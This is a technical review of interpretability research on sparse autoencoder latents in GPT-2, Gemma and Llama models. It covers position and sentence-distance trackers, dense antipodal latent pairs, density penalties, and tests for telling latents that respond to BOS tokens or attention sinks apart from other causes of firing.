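The doubling may have a simpler explanation. Two latents with opposite encoder directions would respond to the same wave, one to its peaks and the other to its troughs, so their average would have twice the wave's frequency. Sun and colleagues found that dense latents tend to form opposite pairs. Scoring each latent separately would show whether such pairs cause the doubling in GPT-2.

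Cho's baseline used a training length of 128 tokens, and Cho lists the lack of full-length training as a limitation. Much of the oscillation may therefore come from positions where GPT-2 SAEs are known to fail.

### Position neurons and other ways to search

Researchers found units that track position before they had SAEs to search. Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, looked at neurons, the hidden units of the feed-forward blocks, in Meta's OPT models. While counting neurons that never fire, they noticed some that fired only at the first few positions. To find more, they recorded how often each neuron was active at every position of 2,048-token texts, and calculated the mutual information between firing and position:

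$$I = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{p=1}^{T}\left[r_p \log\frac{r_p}{r} + (1-r_p)\log\frac{1-r_p}{1-r}\right]$$

Here $r_p$ is the share of texts in which the neuron fires at position $p$, $r$ is its overall firing rate, and $T$ is the number of positions. $I$ is zero if the firing rate doesn't depend on position. Voita and colleagues counted a neuron as positional when $I$ was above 0.05.

The measure works equally well for latents, and unlike the position score it requires only ordinary text. Its weakness is that it depends on how many positions a latent covers. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which proposes SAEs with fewer parameters, uses position entropy instead. Position entropy measures how widely a latent's activations are spread over positions, and a low value marks the latent as positional. The two measures can disagree, as these calculated values for idealised latents in a 2,048-token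 context show.

| Latent fires on | Mutual information (natural log) | Position entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Position 1 only | 0.004 | 0 |
| 100 consecutive positions | 0.20 | 6.6 |
| The whole second half | 0.69 | 10 |
| Half of all tokens, at any position | 0 | 11 |

A cutoff of 0.05 on mutual information misses the first latent, while a low cutoff on entropy finds it but misses the next two. A thorough search should use both.

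Entropy also distinguishes latents that encode absolute position from those that encode position within a sentence. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* describes latent 2909, which fires on a wide variety of tokens, as a detector of sentence-initial positions, but it more likely responds to the start of the input because its entropy is low. If it fired at the start of every sentence, its activations would be spread over the whole context and its entropy would be high.

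#### What the neurons suggest about latents

In the second layer of the 125-million-parameter OPT model, ten neurons each respond to their own ranges of positions, together covering the full context with no redundant neurons. GPT-2's position latents divide the context in a similar way, so this arrangement isn't unique to SAEs. Larger OPT models have no such neurons and depend on position more loosely, although they also use absolute position embeddings.

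Voita and colleagues also trained two small models, one with position embeddings and one without. The model without them still developed neurons that switch on or off past a certain position, but none that respond to sets of narrow position ranges. If rotary models behave similarly, their absolute-position latents should distinguish early positions from late ones and seldom respond only to a narrow range, such as positions 40 to 45. In Gemma 2 2B, most of the known position latents track distance from a text boundary rather than absolute position.

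In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) studied which neurons reappear when GPT-2 is retrained from different random starting weights. They compared five small models with each other, and five medium ones, using 100 million tokens. Only 4.2% of neurons in the small model and 1.2% in the medium one had close counterparts in the other four models of the same size. These included position neurons, concentrated in layers 0 to 2. Gurnee and colleagues found their presence somewhat surprising, since the position embedding could supply the same information directly.

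These results suggest that GPT-2 reliably develops units for position. Chughtai and Lau studied only one SAE, however, so their work doesn't show whether another SAE would find the same 50 latents. Training a few more at this layer from different starting weights would take little compute and would show whether position latents are more stable than the first-token latents, most of which failed to reappear in Llama.

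### Accurate labels can still miss the geometry

Chughtai and Lau object to their own results because a list of latent labels omits how the position vectors are arranged, even though each label can be short and accurate. A reader can't tell from the labels "positions 40 to 45" and "positions 44 to 50" that the two latents point in similar directions, or that the directions follow a curve that bends back towards itself. Printing the whole decoder matrix would include this information without explaining it.

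*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) makes a similar point about years and days of the week. Individual latents cover small overlapping patches of a curve or surface, and only together do they represent its geometry. This matters most when studying how the model uses position. For example, a head that attends to the previous token has to relate each position vector to the one before it, and that relation is a property of the curve, not of any one latent.

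The objection is weaker for readers who only want to know when a latent fires, because the short label is enough for that. A catalogue can serve both kinds of reader if it groups position latents together, orders them by the position where they peak, and plots each one's average activation by position next to any text explanation it has.

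## Finding latents that track distance from a text boundary

GPT-2 Small adds a vector for absolute position to every token, but a rotary model has to compute from the text how far a token is from the last full stop or the start of a paragraph. These distances help with prediction. For example, a model that represents how long the current sentence has run can better predict when it will end. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun and colleagues searched Gemma 2 2B for latents that track three such distances. They also studied why these latents fire on so many tokens, which matters because some SAE trainers now try to remove latents that do.

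### The Spearman test

Sun and colleagues took the Gemma Scope residual-stream SAEs with 16,384 latents and tested the dense latents in each layer, meaning those that fire on more than 10% of tokens. They ran the model on 5,000 contexts of 1,024 tokens, about 5.1 million tokens in total. For each token, they projected the residual-stream vector $\mathbf{x}$ onto latent $i$'s decoder direction $\mathbf{d}_i$:

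$$p_i(\mathbf{x}) = \mathbf{d}_i^\top \mathbf{x}$$

They then compared this projection with the token's distance from the last full stop, the last newline and the start of the input. These boundaries stand in for the start of a sentence, a paragraph and the context. The comparison uses Spearman's rank correlation, which replaces each value by its rank and measures how well the two rankings agree. Without ties, it is

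$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_k \delta_k^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $\delta_k$ is the difference between token $k$'s two ranks and $n$ is the number of tokens. A value of 1 means that the projection always rises with distance, and −1 means that it always falls. A latent counts as a sentence, paragraph or context tracker if the absolute value of $\rho$ for that boundary is above 0.4.

Here is the calculation for an invented latent on an invented sentence that follows a full stop.

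| Token | Distance | Rank of distance | Projection | Rank of projection | $\delta^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 1 | 1 | 9.0 | 6 | 25 |
| dog | 2 | 2 | 5.5 | 4 | 4 |
| slept | 3 | 3 | 6.0 | 5 | 4 |
| by | 4 | 4 | 2.0 | 3 | 1 |
| the | 5 | 5 | 1.0 | 2 | 9 |
| door | 6 | 6 | −3.0 | 1 | 25 |

The squared differences add up to 68, so

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \times 68}{6 \times 35} \approx -0.94$$

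The latent is a sentence tracker whose projection is highest at the start of the sentence. Because $\rho$ depends only on the order of the values, it would be the same if the projection on "The" were 9,000 instead of 9.0. A few tokens with massive activations can therefore hardly affect $\rho$, though they could largely determine a Pearson correlation over the same data.

The cutoff of 0.4 is fairly loose, since distance accounts for only 16% of the variance in the ranks at that value. Sun and colleagues chose it after plotting $\rho$ for every dense latent and seeing a separate group of outliers for each boundary.

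The test can miss two kinds of position latent. A latent whose projection rises and then falls over a stretch of positions, as in GPT-2, can have a $\rho$ near zero because Spearman's correlation only detects steady increases or decreases. A latent that fires only on the first token of each sentence would have a density of about 5% if sentences averaged 20 tokens, so a test limited to dense latents would exclude it.

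### Why the test uses the projection

Sun and colleagues hypothesise that a latent's direction encodes position even when the value is too low for the latent to fire. Correlating distance with the latent's activation would miss any positional information in these low values, because JumpReLU sets every value below the latent's threshold to zero. Activations do show when a latent fires, which is what a catalogue is meant to record.

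In the worked example, suppose for simplicity that the latent fires whenever the projection exceeds 5. Its activations are then 9.0, 5.5, 6.0, 0, 0 and 0. The last three tokens are tied, and $\rho$ weakens from −0.94 to −0.88. With a threshold of 8, only "The" activates the latent, and $\rho$ is −0.65, although the underlying direction hasn't changed.

This effect is large for latents that fire less often. If a latent fires on a fraction $p$ of tokens, and distances have few ties, the strongest correlation its activations can have with distance is about

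$$|\rho|_{\max} = \sqrt{1-(1-p)^3}$$

The highest possible correlation between a latent's activation and distance is 0.94 if the latent fires on half of all tokens, 0.52 if it fires on 10%, and 0.38 if it fires on 5%. With a cutoff of 0.4, a test on activations would reject a latent that fires on 5% of tokens, however closely it tracked distance. Testing the projection instead avoids this limit.

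The test describes the decoder direction, but the latent's firing may follow that direction only loosely, because the encoder direction determines when the latent fires and the two directions can differ. The projection also includes anything else the model writes along the decoder direction. For a catalogue, it makes sense to use the projection to find candidates and then plot each candidate's activation against distance before describing when it fires.

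### What the test found

In Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers, sentence and paragraph trackers are prominent before layer 10, while context trackers appear throughout. This may be because earlier layers hold more information about the form of the text, while the last layers mostly prepare the output. Sun and colleagues found such a shift among dense latents in general. The subspace spanned by the densest latents is similar across layers 0 to 4 and across layers 10 to 22, but differs between these two groups of layers.

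Three latents from layer 5 illustrate the categories:

- Latent 4341 is a sentence tracker. Its projection is high at the beginnings of sentences and also on topic sentences, the ones that introduce what a paragraph is about.
- Latent 8680 is a paragraph tracker, with a high projection at the beginnings of paragraphs.
- Latent 697 tracks distance from the start of the context.

Sun and colleagues checked latent 8680 by adding newlines to a text without starting new paragraphs. The latent did not respond to them as it does to real paragraph breaks, so "distance from the last newline" would be the wrong label, even though the latent passed a test based on that distance. The latent seems to track where the text moves to a new point, which the model can detect only from the words. Latent 4341's response to topic sentences also suggests a mixture of position and meaning. These are single examples,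 so they don't show how many of the other trackers behave this way.

Full stops are also an imperfect stand-in for sentence boundaries, because abbreviations such as "Dr." contain them mid-sentence and questions end without them. These errors usually weaken the measured correlation, so $\rho$ may be too low for a latent that tracks true sentence boundaries.

#### Separating sentence trackers from paragraph trackers

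Latents with a high correlation for full stops also tend to have a high correlation for newlines, because a newline often comes right after a full stop. Sun and colleagues plotted the two correlations against each other and found sentence and paragraph trackers hard to tell apart. In their overview of all layers, they give each latent one category and count a latent that passes both tests as a sentence tracker, so the overview may undercount paragraph trackers.

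A partial correlation could help here. It estimates how strongly a latent $x$ follows the distance from a full stop, $s$, once the distance from a newline, $n$, has been taken into account:

$$\rho_{xs\cdot n} = \frac{\rho_{xs}-\rho_{xn}\,\rho_{sn}}{\sqrt{(1-\rho_{xn}^2)(1-\rho_{sn}^2)}}$$

Suppose a latent has a correlation of 0.5 with distance from a full stop and 0.6 with distance from a newline, and the two distances have a correlation of 0.5 with each other. The latent passes both tests. Controlling for the other distance, its partial correlation is 0.29 for full stops and 0.47 for newlines, so it is better described as tracking paragraphs than sentences.

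Some latents may be real mixtures of sentence distance $s$ and paragraph distance $n$. If the model represents the two distances in separate directions, an SAE could reconstruct them equally well with latents for $s$ and $n$ or with latents for $s+n$ and $s-n$. Both distances are nearly always nonzero, so the two options activate about the same number of latents, and the sparsity penalty hardly favours separate latents. If $s$ and $n$ were independent and had equal variance, each mixed latent would have a correlation of about 0.7 in magnitude with each distance. Sun and colleagues suggest that such mixing may explain part of the overlap.

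*High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, an earlier workshop version of the paper, adds some support by reporting that SAEs trained from different random starting weights find the same dense subspace but not the same individual latents. Latent 8680's index and exact direction may therefore be specific to one training run, even though the subspace containing it is a property of the model. To find out what the model represents about distance, one could predict each distance from all the dense latents together instead of testing them one by one.

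### Antipodal pairs

Many dense latents come in pairs whose directions are nearly opposite, which Sun and colleagues call antipodal pairs. They measure this with an antipodality score:

$$a_i = \max_{j\neq i}\;\cos(\mathbf{e}_i,\mathbf{e}_j)\,\cos(\mathbf{d}_i,\mathbf{d}_j)$$

Here $\mathbf{e}$ is an encoder direction and $\mathbf{d}$ is a decoder direction. If two latents have an encoder cosine of −0.97 and a decoder cosine of −0.98, the product of the cosines is 0.95. For two unrelated latents with cosines of 0.02 and 0.05, the product is 0.001.

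Two latents with a high score aren't necessarily opposite, since near-duplicates with cosines of 0.97 and 0.98 would also have a product of 0.95. Sun and colleagues therefore checked each cosine separately and found that scores approached 1 only when both cosines were close to −1. Most dense latents, particularly those that fire on more than 30% of tokens, score above 0.9. The pattern also appeared in TopK SAEs for layer 11 of GPT-2 and layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, and in the Gemma Scope SAE for layer 16.

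A pair of latents represents opposite directions of a single variable. For sentence position, one latent might fire early in a sentence and its partner later. Their projections are almost exact mirror images, so their $\rho$ values are nearly equal in magnitude but opposite in sign, and both latents pass the test or both fail. Counting latents can therefore count the same variable twice. A catalogue should list the two together, because their descriptions are more informative side by side than as unrelated entries.

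#### Why an SAE uses two latents

In *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, Dorrell (2026) derived the pairs from the training objective. An SAE latent can't have a negative activation, so one latent can only add its direction to the SAE's constant vector. If a variable is spread evenly from 0 to 10 and the constant is at 0, a single latent has to supply the whole value, and its activation averages 5. If the constant is at 5, one latent can cover values above 5 and another with the opposite direction can cover values below 5. Each then fires on half of the tokens, and their total activation averages 2.5, which halves an L1 penalty.

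Dorrell showed that two latents are enough even when there is a cluster of very high values, at least when the data vary along only one direction. When the sparsity penalty is small, the best constant is the median. If the variable sits at its minimum on more than half of the tokens, the median equals that minimum and one latent is enough. Otherwise the best solution uses two opposite latents. This fits the observation that dense latents rarely fire on more than 50% of tokens.

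The proof covers an idealised SAE with an L1 penalty. Gemma Scope instead penalises the number of active latents, but a similar argument probably applies. The SAE can leave both latents off when the variable is close enough to the constant, and if the values are evenly spread, about twice as many tokens lie within a given distance of the middle as of one end. If the pairs form because activations can't be negative, they should disappear in an SAE that allows both signs. Dorrell says they do, but cites earlier work rather than a new experiment.

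There are two latents because of how SAEs work, but the variable they share may come from the model. This distinction matters for the disagreement over whether dense latents are worth keeping.

### Does the density come from the model?

Sun and colleagues ran an ablation to test whether dense latents are an accident of training. They trained a TopK SAE on layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B with a billion tokens of web text and identified the subspace that its dense latents span. They then set that part of every activation vector to zero and trained a new SAE on what was left. As a control, they trained a third SAE after instead removing the subspace spanned by an equal number of non-dense latents.

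With the dense subspace gone, the new SAE learned almost no dense latents, while the control SAE still learned many. The result was the same with 16,384 and 32,768 latents. The number of dense latents settled within about the first 100,000 training steps, so longer training would probably not remove them.

The experiment is good evidence that dense latents depend on particular directions in the activations. If training produced them regardless of the data, they should have formed again in the remaining directions. But the control matched only the number of latents removed. Dense latents may account for far more of the variance than the latents removed in the control, which would make the comparison weak. A better control would remove the same amount of variance.

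A more serious problem for position latents is that the ablation was done at layer 25, the last layer, while sentence and paragraph trackers are mostly found before layer 10. In the Gemma Scope SAE for layer 25, about 40% of dense latents have more than a fifth of their encoder direction's norm in ten directions that have little direct effect on which token the model predicts. Some of these latents help set how confident its predictions are. Another 20% of dense latents promote or suppress next tokens that begin with a certain letter. The ablation therefore probably removed few sentence or paragraph trackers, and it isn't direct evidence about them. Repeating it at layer 5 would take little compute, since Sun and colleagues estimate that their experiments, apart from the language-model judging, took about 30 hours on an A6000 graphics card.

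They also note that they explained fewer than half of the dense latents. Some of the rest may be noisy sums of several sparse features, and their tests can't distinguish those from a variable that the model represents densely. Their interpretations come mainly from one model, with one SAE width and one sparsity level per layer.

Even among the explained latents, position can be hard to separate from topic. Some dense latents in the middle layers fire on long runs of consecutive tokens, then stop when the subject changes and their antipodal partners start firing. In one text, latent 7541 in layer 12 fired on facts about a casino, and its partner, latent 2009, fired on the search for a buyer. In another text, the same two latents separated passages about healthcare from passages about a press conference. Since subjects often change at paragraph breaks, a latent like this could correlate somewhat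 with distance from a newline without tracking it.

### Training SAEs to avoid dense latents

*Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research* (Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2025) describes an attempt at Google DeepMind to prevent dense latents from forming by changing the penalty. The researchers tried this because dense latents often seem uninterpretable. Senthooran Rajamanoharan also worked on the study that defends dense latents and on Gemma Scope 2, so the disagreement is not between separate groups of researchers.

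The usual L0 penalty does not discourage dense latents in particular. If latent $i$ has density $f_i$, the average penalty per token is $\lambda\sum_i f_i$. One latent that fires on 40% of tokens adds the same amount as eight latents that fire on 5% each. Smith and colleagues added a term that grows with the square of the density. Up to constant factors, the new penalty is

$$\lambda\sum_i f_i\left(1+\frac{f_i}{f_0}\right)$$

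where $f_0$ is the density at which the squared term becomes as large as the ordinary one. They chose it to suppress latents that fire on more than about 10% of tokens.

| | L0 penalty, in units of $\lambda$ | With squared term, $f_0 = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| One latent with density 40% | 0.4 | 2.0 |
| Eight latents with density 5% | 0.4 | 0.6 |

The researchers trained SAEs with 131,000 latents on layer 20 of the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B. The new penalty largely eliminated dense latents and barely changed the rest of the density distribution. Reconstruction was slightly worse at the same L0 but still compared well with TopK and Gated SAEs. Text explanations of the latents scored about the same or somewhat better once the researchers gave frequent latents more weight.

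Smith and colleagues were unsure whether this was an improvement. They had not tried the SAEs on tasks such as steering a model's output, and they said dense latents might be meaningful directions that nobody had yet interpreted. The penalty might also just split each dense latent into several rarer ones that were no easier to understand. A commenter on *Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs*, the part of the update about the penalty, argued that this could move an SAE further from the model's own features even as its interpretability scores rose. The researchers replied that something like this was "pretty plausible".

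McDougall and colleagues nevertheless used a version of the method for Gemma Scope 2. Their main penalty keeps L0 near a chosen target, and a second one penalizes high-density latents. They report that an aggressive setting eliminated every latent with a density above 10%, measured on 50,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens, excluding special tokens.

This result is consistent with the ablation. Gemma could represent sentence position in a single direction at every token, but an SAE could describe that direction with many rare latents if the penalty favoured them. The researchers disagree mainly about which description is more useful. For position, the dense one seems better, because a pair of latents and a plot against distance can describe one smoothly varying quantity compactly.

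A search modelled on the Gemma 2 study would also give a misleading result on Gemma Scope 2. It would start by selecting latents with a density above 10%, and since there are none, it would yield no position trackers in any layer. That result would be due to the penalty and would not be evidence about Gemma 3. A better search of this suite would test every latent, using the projection so that low density doesn't limit the correlation.

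### Where the position information might go

Changing the SAE's penalty doesn't change the language model, so any sentence-position signal is still in the model's activations. A density histogram can show that the dense latents are gone, but not what replaced them. There are at least three possibilities, and the following signs would help distinguish them.

| What happens to position | What to look for |
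|---|---|
| Narrower position latents replace the dense pair | Many latents below 10% density, each active over a short range of distances |
| Content latents absorb it | No single latent follows distance closely, but all latents together predict it well |
| The SAE leaves it out | Distance is easy to predict from the original activations but not from the SAE's output |

The table of penalties shows why training favours the first outcome. Dividing a latent with a density of 40% into eight equal parts reduces its penalty from 2.0 to 0.6 without changing L0. A sentence tracker could split into latents for tokens 1 to 3, tokens 4 to 6 and so on, much like the position latents in GPT-2. Each would be easy to label, so explanation scores could rise even though the catalogue would be longer and contain less information about how the positions relate.

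In the second case, there might be separate latents for "start of a sentence in a legal text" and "start of a sentence in a recipe". An explanation of either latent would probably mention only the law or the cooking. The third case would increase the reconstruction error, but perhaps too little to notice, since reconstruction was only slightly worse under the new penalty.

A direct test would be to train two SAEs on the same layer, one with the density penalty and one without, and fit linear models to predict distance from the text boundary, using each SAE's latents, output and error separately as inputs. Early layers would be the best to test first, because sentence and paragraph trackers are most common there in Gemma 2.

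### Treating each token as independent

There is a more basic objection to how SAEs handle position. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Priors in Time*, argue that SAE training wrongly treats tokens as independent of one another. They read the training loss as a statement about probabilities, in which the reconstruction error measures how well the latents account for the data, and the sparsity penalty expresses what the latents are expected to look like beforehand. The penalty is a sum over tokens, and a sum in the loss corresponds to a product of probabilities:

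$$P(\mathbf{z}_1,\dots,\mathbf{z}_T) \propto \prod_{t=1}^{T}\exp\big(-\lambda R(\mathbf{z}_t)\big)$$

Here $\mathbf{z}_t$ holds the latent activations at token $t$, and $R$ is the penalty. Since the product has a separate factor for each token, it implies that which latents are active at one token is independent of which are active at the next. The product also implies that the number of active latents should follow the same distribution at every position.

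Measurements on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B conflict with both assumptions. Lubana and colleagues found that the intrinsic dimension of the activations, roughly the number of independent quantities needed to describe them, rises steadily with position. They also found that the preceding 500 tokens could account for up to 80% of the variance in a token's vector. Chance explains some of this, since 500 random directions would capture about 22% of a vector with Gemma 2 2B's 2,304 coordinates, but the token still shares a lot of information with those before it.

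Distance from a boundary is an extreme case of this dependence. It goes up by one at each token until the next boundary, so its value at one token almost completely predicts its value at the next. An ordinary SAE nevertheless encodes it from scratch at every token, and the sparsity penalty counts the active latent each time. A density penalty penalizes this lasting signal further. On this view, the high density of position trackers is a reason to change the SAE's assumptions about time rather than to suppress the trackers.

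SAEs can learn slow-moving variables despite the independence assumption, as the trackers in Gemma 2 2B show, but training doesn't reward the predictability of those variables. The sparsity assumption is stricter in some SAEs than in others. TopK activates the same number of latents on every token, however much context the token has, while JumpReLU can activate more at later positions. Gemma Scope 2's main penalty may reduce that flexibility, because it penalises departures from the target L0 and appears to apply to each token separately.

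Lubana and colleagues propose a Temporal SAE, which splits each activation into a part predicted from earlier tokens and a sparse part for new information. On web text, a Temporal SAE for Gemma 2 2B explained 79% of the variance, the same as a BatchTopK SAE. Latents that track distance from a boundary would test this design well. The steady count within a sentence should appear in the predicted part, and the reset at each new sentence should appear in the sparse part, where a latent could mark the boundary with a single activation.

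## Finding latents that respond to the BOS token or to attention sinks

Google DeepMind excluded BOS activations from Gemma Scope's training data, so its SAEs were not trained to reconstruct them. But Neuronpedia labels latent 3358, in the 16,384-latent SAE for layer 1 of Gemma 2 9B, as "occurrences of" the BOS token, and latents in other layers have similar labels. A latent can fire on BOS without being trained on it, because the encoder computes an activation for any input vector. Distinguishing this side effect from a real BOS, first-position or sink latent requires further tests.

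### Firing on an unfamiliar vector

In Lieberum and colleagues' SAEs, a latent's score grows with the norm of its input, while its threshold stays fixed. For example, a latent with an encoder direction of length 1, a bias of 0 and a threshold of 10 fires when the input's norm times its cosine similarity with that direction exceeds 10.

| | Ordinary token | BOS |
|---|---|---|
| Norm of the vector | 100 | 3,000 |
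| Cosine with the encoder direction | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Score | 3 | 90 |
| Does the latent fire? | No | Yes |

A cosine of 0.03 is close to chance, because the cosine between two random directions in Gemma 2 9B's 3,584 dimensions has a standard deviation of about 0.017. At a norm of 3,000, any cosine above 0.0033 passes the threshold, so about 42% of random directions would pass, or roughly 6,900 of 16,384 latents. At a norm of 100, a latent would need a cosine of 0.1, and almost none would reach it by chance.

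The 6,900 is only an illustration, because real encoder directions aren't random and their thresholds differ. But it suggests an easy first check, counting the latents active on BOS. The SAE that contains latent 3358 averages 69 active latents per token. If thousands are active on BOS, it means very little that one particular latent is among them. The check doesn't work for TopK SAEs, such as those in Qwen Scope, because they never activate more than $K$ latents on any vector.

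A latent can fire because the input vector lacks a component that ordinary activations have, not only because the vector is long. Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024), in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, gave a vector of zeros to a Gemma Scope encoder for layer 14 of Gemma 2 2B. Latent 4888 had an activation of 89, and several others fired too. Ordinary activations at that layer always contain a large component pointing away from latent 4888's direction, which the encoder cancels by adding a large positive constant. Without that component, the constant alone makes the latent fire.

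Mayne and colleagues studied steering vectors, which are differences between a model's activations on contrasting prompts. These vectors have much smaller norms than ordinary activations, but scaling them up did not solve the problem because it did not restore the missing component. The BOS vector may also lack some of the usual components, in which case latents could fire on it even at a layer where its norm is ordinary.

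### What each explanation predicts

| Test | BOS latent | First-position latent | Sink latent | Off-distribution response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace BOS with another token | Stops firing | Fires on the new token | Fires on the new token if it is a sink | Fires on the new token if its vector is very long |
| Keep BOS and insert another one later | Fires on both | Fires on the first only | Fires on the second if it is a sink | Fires on the second if its vector is very long |
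| Drop BOS | Stops firing | Fires on the first word | Follows the sink | Follows the long vectors |
| Plot firing by position | First position only | First position only | First position and scattered later ones | Wherever vectors are very long |
| Compare firing with attention received, leaving out the first position | No relation | No relation | Strong relation | Follows length more than attention |
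| Compare directions with the massive-activation direction | Encoder and decoder aligned | Encoder and decoder aligned | Encoder and decoder aligned | Encoder barely aligned, decoder unrelated |
| Check full stops and newlines | Silent | Silent | Fires on those that are sinks | Fires on those with very long vectors |
| Shrink the BOS vector to an ordinary norm | Still fires | Still fires | Still fires | Stops, if length was the cause |

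The table assumes that the first token has massive activations, as it does in most of the models discussed so far. Its predictions for sink latents and off-distribution responses are similar in most rows because sinks usually have very long vectors. Comparing directions and shrinking the vector are the best tests for telling them apart. In the worked example, shrinking the BOS vector to a norm of 100 reduces the score from 90 to 3 and the latent stops firing, while a latent with a cosine of 0.8 would still score 80. The zero vector is a useful control because a latent like 4888, which fires on almost anything that lacks the usual components, would pass the shrinking test for the wrong reason.

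### Changing the first token

The effect of removing BOS depends on how the model was trained. Barbero and colleagues found that removing it also removed the sink in models trained with BOS always in first position. Models they trained without BOS still formed a sink at the first token, though it was slightly weaker.

Gemma 2 behaves like the first kind of model. Delisle and Tan found that leaving BOS out of Gemma 2 2B's input cut PC1's share of the variance from 76.5% to 8.8%. With the sink and the long vector both gone, a BOS latent, a sink latent and a latent with an off-distribution response should all stop firing. Dropping or replacing BOS can therefore identify a first-position latent in Gemma 2 but can't tell the other three apart. The model also predicts text badly without BOS. Inserting a second BOS while keeping the first is a better test, provided one also measures whether the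 second becomes a sink.

Llama 3.1 8B suits the replacement test better, because almost any token in first position develops massive activations. A latent that stops firing when another token replaces BOS probably depends on BOS itself. With BOS in place, PC1's dominance comes almost entirely from the first position. Without BOS, however, PC1's share is still 91.3% when the first position is excluded, so Llama must also produce very long vectors later in the text. If a latent that seemed to respond to the first position also starts firing on those later tokens, it is more likely to be a sink latent or an off-distribution response.

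In a rotary model, "first position" can also be a misleading label for a latent. Suppose the input is one token repeated many times, with no BOS. Every position then attends to copies of the same value vector, so the attention output is the same whatever the weights are. This holds at every layer, so all positions have identical vectors throughout the model. A latent that fires on the first token must therefore fire on all of them, which means it detects a token with no different token before it. This does not apply to GPT-2, which adds a different position vector at each position.

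### Position, attention and delimiters

A plot of firing by position should count positions from the first real token. Batching software often pads short texts, and padding on the left moves BOS away from index 0. This may have happened in one of Delisle and Tan's measurements. In 512-token contexts, excluding index 0 left PC1's share in Gemma 2 2B unchanged at 70.8%, while excluding special tokens reduced it to 11.8%.

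When comparing latents with attention, it makes sense to use only heads that have a sink. The other heads that Sun and colleagues studied attend by content, so averaging over all heads would weaken the correlation. The first position should also be excluded, because otherwise a single token per text would make a pure BOS latent correlate strongly with attention received.

The attention a token receives is different from the attention it gives to the sink. Delisle and Tan tried to predict how much attention each later token gives the first token in the next layer. In Llama 3.1 8B, PC1 accounted for about 1% of the variance in this attention, while the rest of the token's vector accounted for 94%. A latent may therefore track how much a token attends to the sink without ever firing on the sink itself. Using "sink latents" for both this kind of latent and those that fire on the sink would conflate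 two different roles.

Full stops and newlines provide the cleanest comparison, because the same token is a sink in some places and not in others. A sink latent should fire only on the full stops that act as sinks, while a punctuation latent should fire on all of them.

Attention sinks later in a sequence may closely resemble the BOS token. *Mitigating Attention Sinks and Massive Activations in Audio-Visual Speech Recognition with LLMs* (2025) reports that, in a Llama-based model that transcribes speech from sound and video, the vectors of later sink tokens point in nearly the same direction as the BOS vector. Rotating two of these vectors away from that direction removed both the sinks and the massive activations, and rotating an ordinary token's vector towards it created both.

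If text models behave the same way, an SAE trained without BOS could still learn a sink latent from full stops and newlines, and that latent would also fire on BOS. This could have happened in Gemma Scope, which removed only special tokens from its training data. However, without special tokens, PC1 accounts for only about 15% of the variance in the middle of Gemma 2 2B, so ordinary text has a much less dominant direction for an SAE to learn.

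### Encoder and decoder directions

A latent's decoder direction is better evidence that it represents BOS than the fact that it fires there. An SAE trained on BOS has to reconstruct the BOS activation vector, so at least some of its decoder directions must point partly towards that vector. A latent that fires on BOS by accident doesn't need such a direction, and its output there adds error.

The reference direction can be the average vector of the sink tokens minus the average vector of ordinary ones. PC1 also works if the data include the sinks, but PC1 computed without BOS may be a different direction altogether. Delisle and Tan measure alignment by the squared cosine:

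$$a_i = \cos^2(\mathbf{d}_i,\mathbf{v}_1)$$

For a random direction in 4,096 dimensions, the alignment $a_i$ averages about 0.00024. The tiles, the latents that jointly rebuild PC1, have alignments of at least 0.01 in some models and 0.03 in others. Latents with an alignment of at least 0.6 are much rarer. Four of the ten main SAEs had one such latent, the SAE for Gemma 2 2B had two, and the other five had none. Unlike the tiles, these latents reappeared in every training run.

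High alignment does not prove that a latent responds to BOS. The study of dense latents in Gemma Scope found pairs of opposite latents that align with PC1 but fire on a large share of ordinary tokens. Alignment should therefore be read together with the latent's density and the plot of its firing by position.

Latent 6183, in an early SAE by Joseph Bloom for layer 6 of the first-generation Gemma 2B, looks much more like a learned BOS latent. On Neuronpedia, coordinate 674 accounts for 12.6% of the summed absolute values of the latent's decoder direction. The next two coordinates account for 1.5% and 0.7%, so coordinate 674 must hold about 70% or more of the squared length. The direction also raises the BOS token's output score by 16.55, compared with 2.53 for the next-highest token. The next step would be to check whether coordinate 674 carries the model's massive activation. If it does,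 Bloom's training data probably included BOS.

The weights can also show whether a latent helps a token attract attention. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) traces a latent's decoder direction into the next attention layer. One measure asks whether the latent changes what its own token looks for, and another whether it makes that token a more attractive target for later ones. For one head, ignoring normalisation and rotary position, an active latent changes the score from a later query $\mathbf{q}$ by

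$$f_i\,\mathbf{q}^\top W_K\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

where $f_i$ is the activation and $W_K$ the head's key matrix. A sink latent should make this positive for most queries in the heads that have a sink. A latent that follows how much a token uses the sink should show up in the first measure instead. Neither measure requires an input with BOS, which is convenient for Gemma 2. However, normalisation is a poor thing to ignore at a sink, where it shrinks every coordinate except the massive ones almost to nothing.

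### Latent 3358

Latent 3358 has a density of 0.857%, measured on 24,576 prompts of 128 tokens. One token in 128 is 0.78%, so the density is consistent with the latent firing on BOS in every prompt and occasionally on other tokens. But density alone isn't enough to infer this pattern, as two other Gemma Scope latents with BOS labels show.

| Latent | Model and layer | Density | Prompts | Approximate firings |
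|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3358 | Gemma 2 9B, layer 1 | 0.857% | 24,576 | 27,000 |
| 10545 | Gemma 2 2B, layer 5 | 0.206% | 36,864 | 9,700 |
| 14186 | Gemma 2 2B, layer 25 | 34.9% | 36,864 | 1,650,000 |

The BOS vector at the first position is the same in every prompt, so a latent fires on it in all of them or in none. According to Neuronpedia's density figure, latent 10545 fired about 9,700 times in 36,864 prompts, which is less than once per prompt. Either some prompts don't begin with BOS, the count excludes BOS, or the latent doesn't fire on BOS at the first position.

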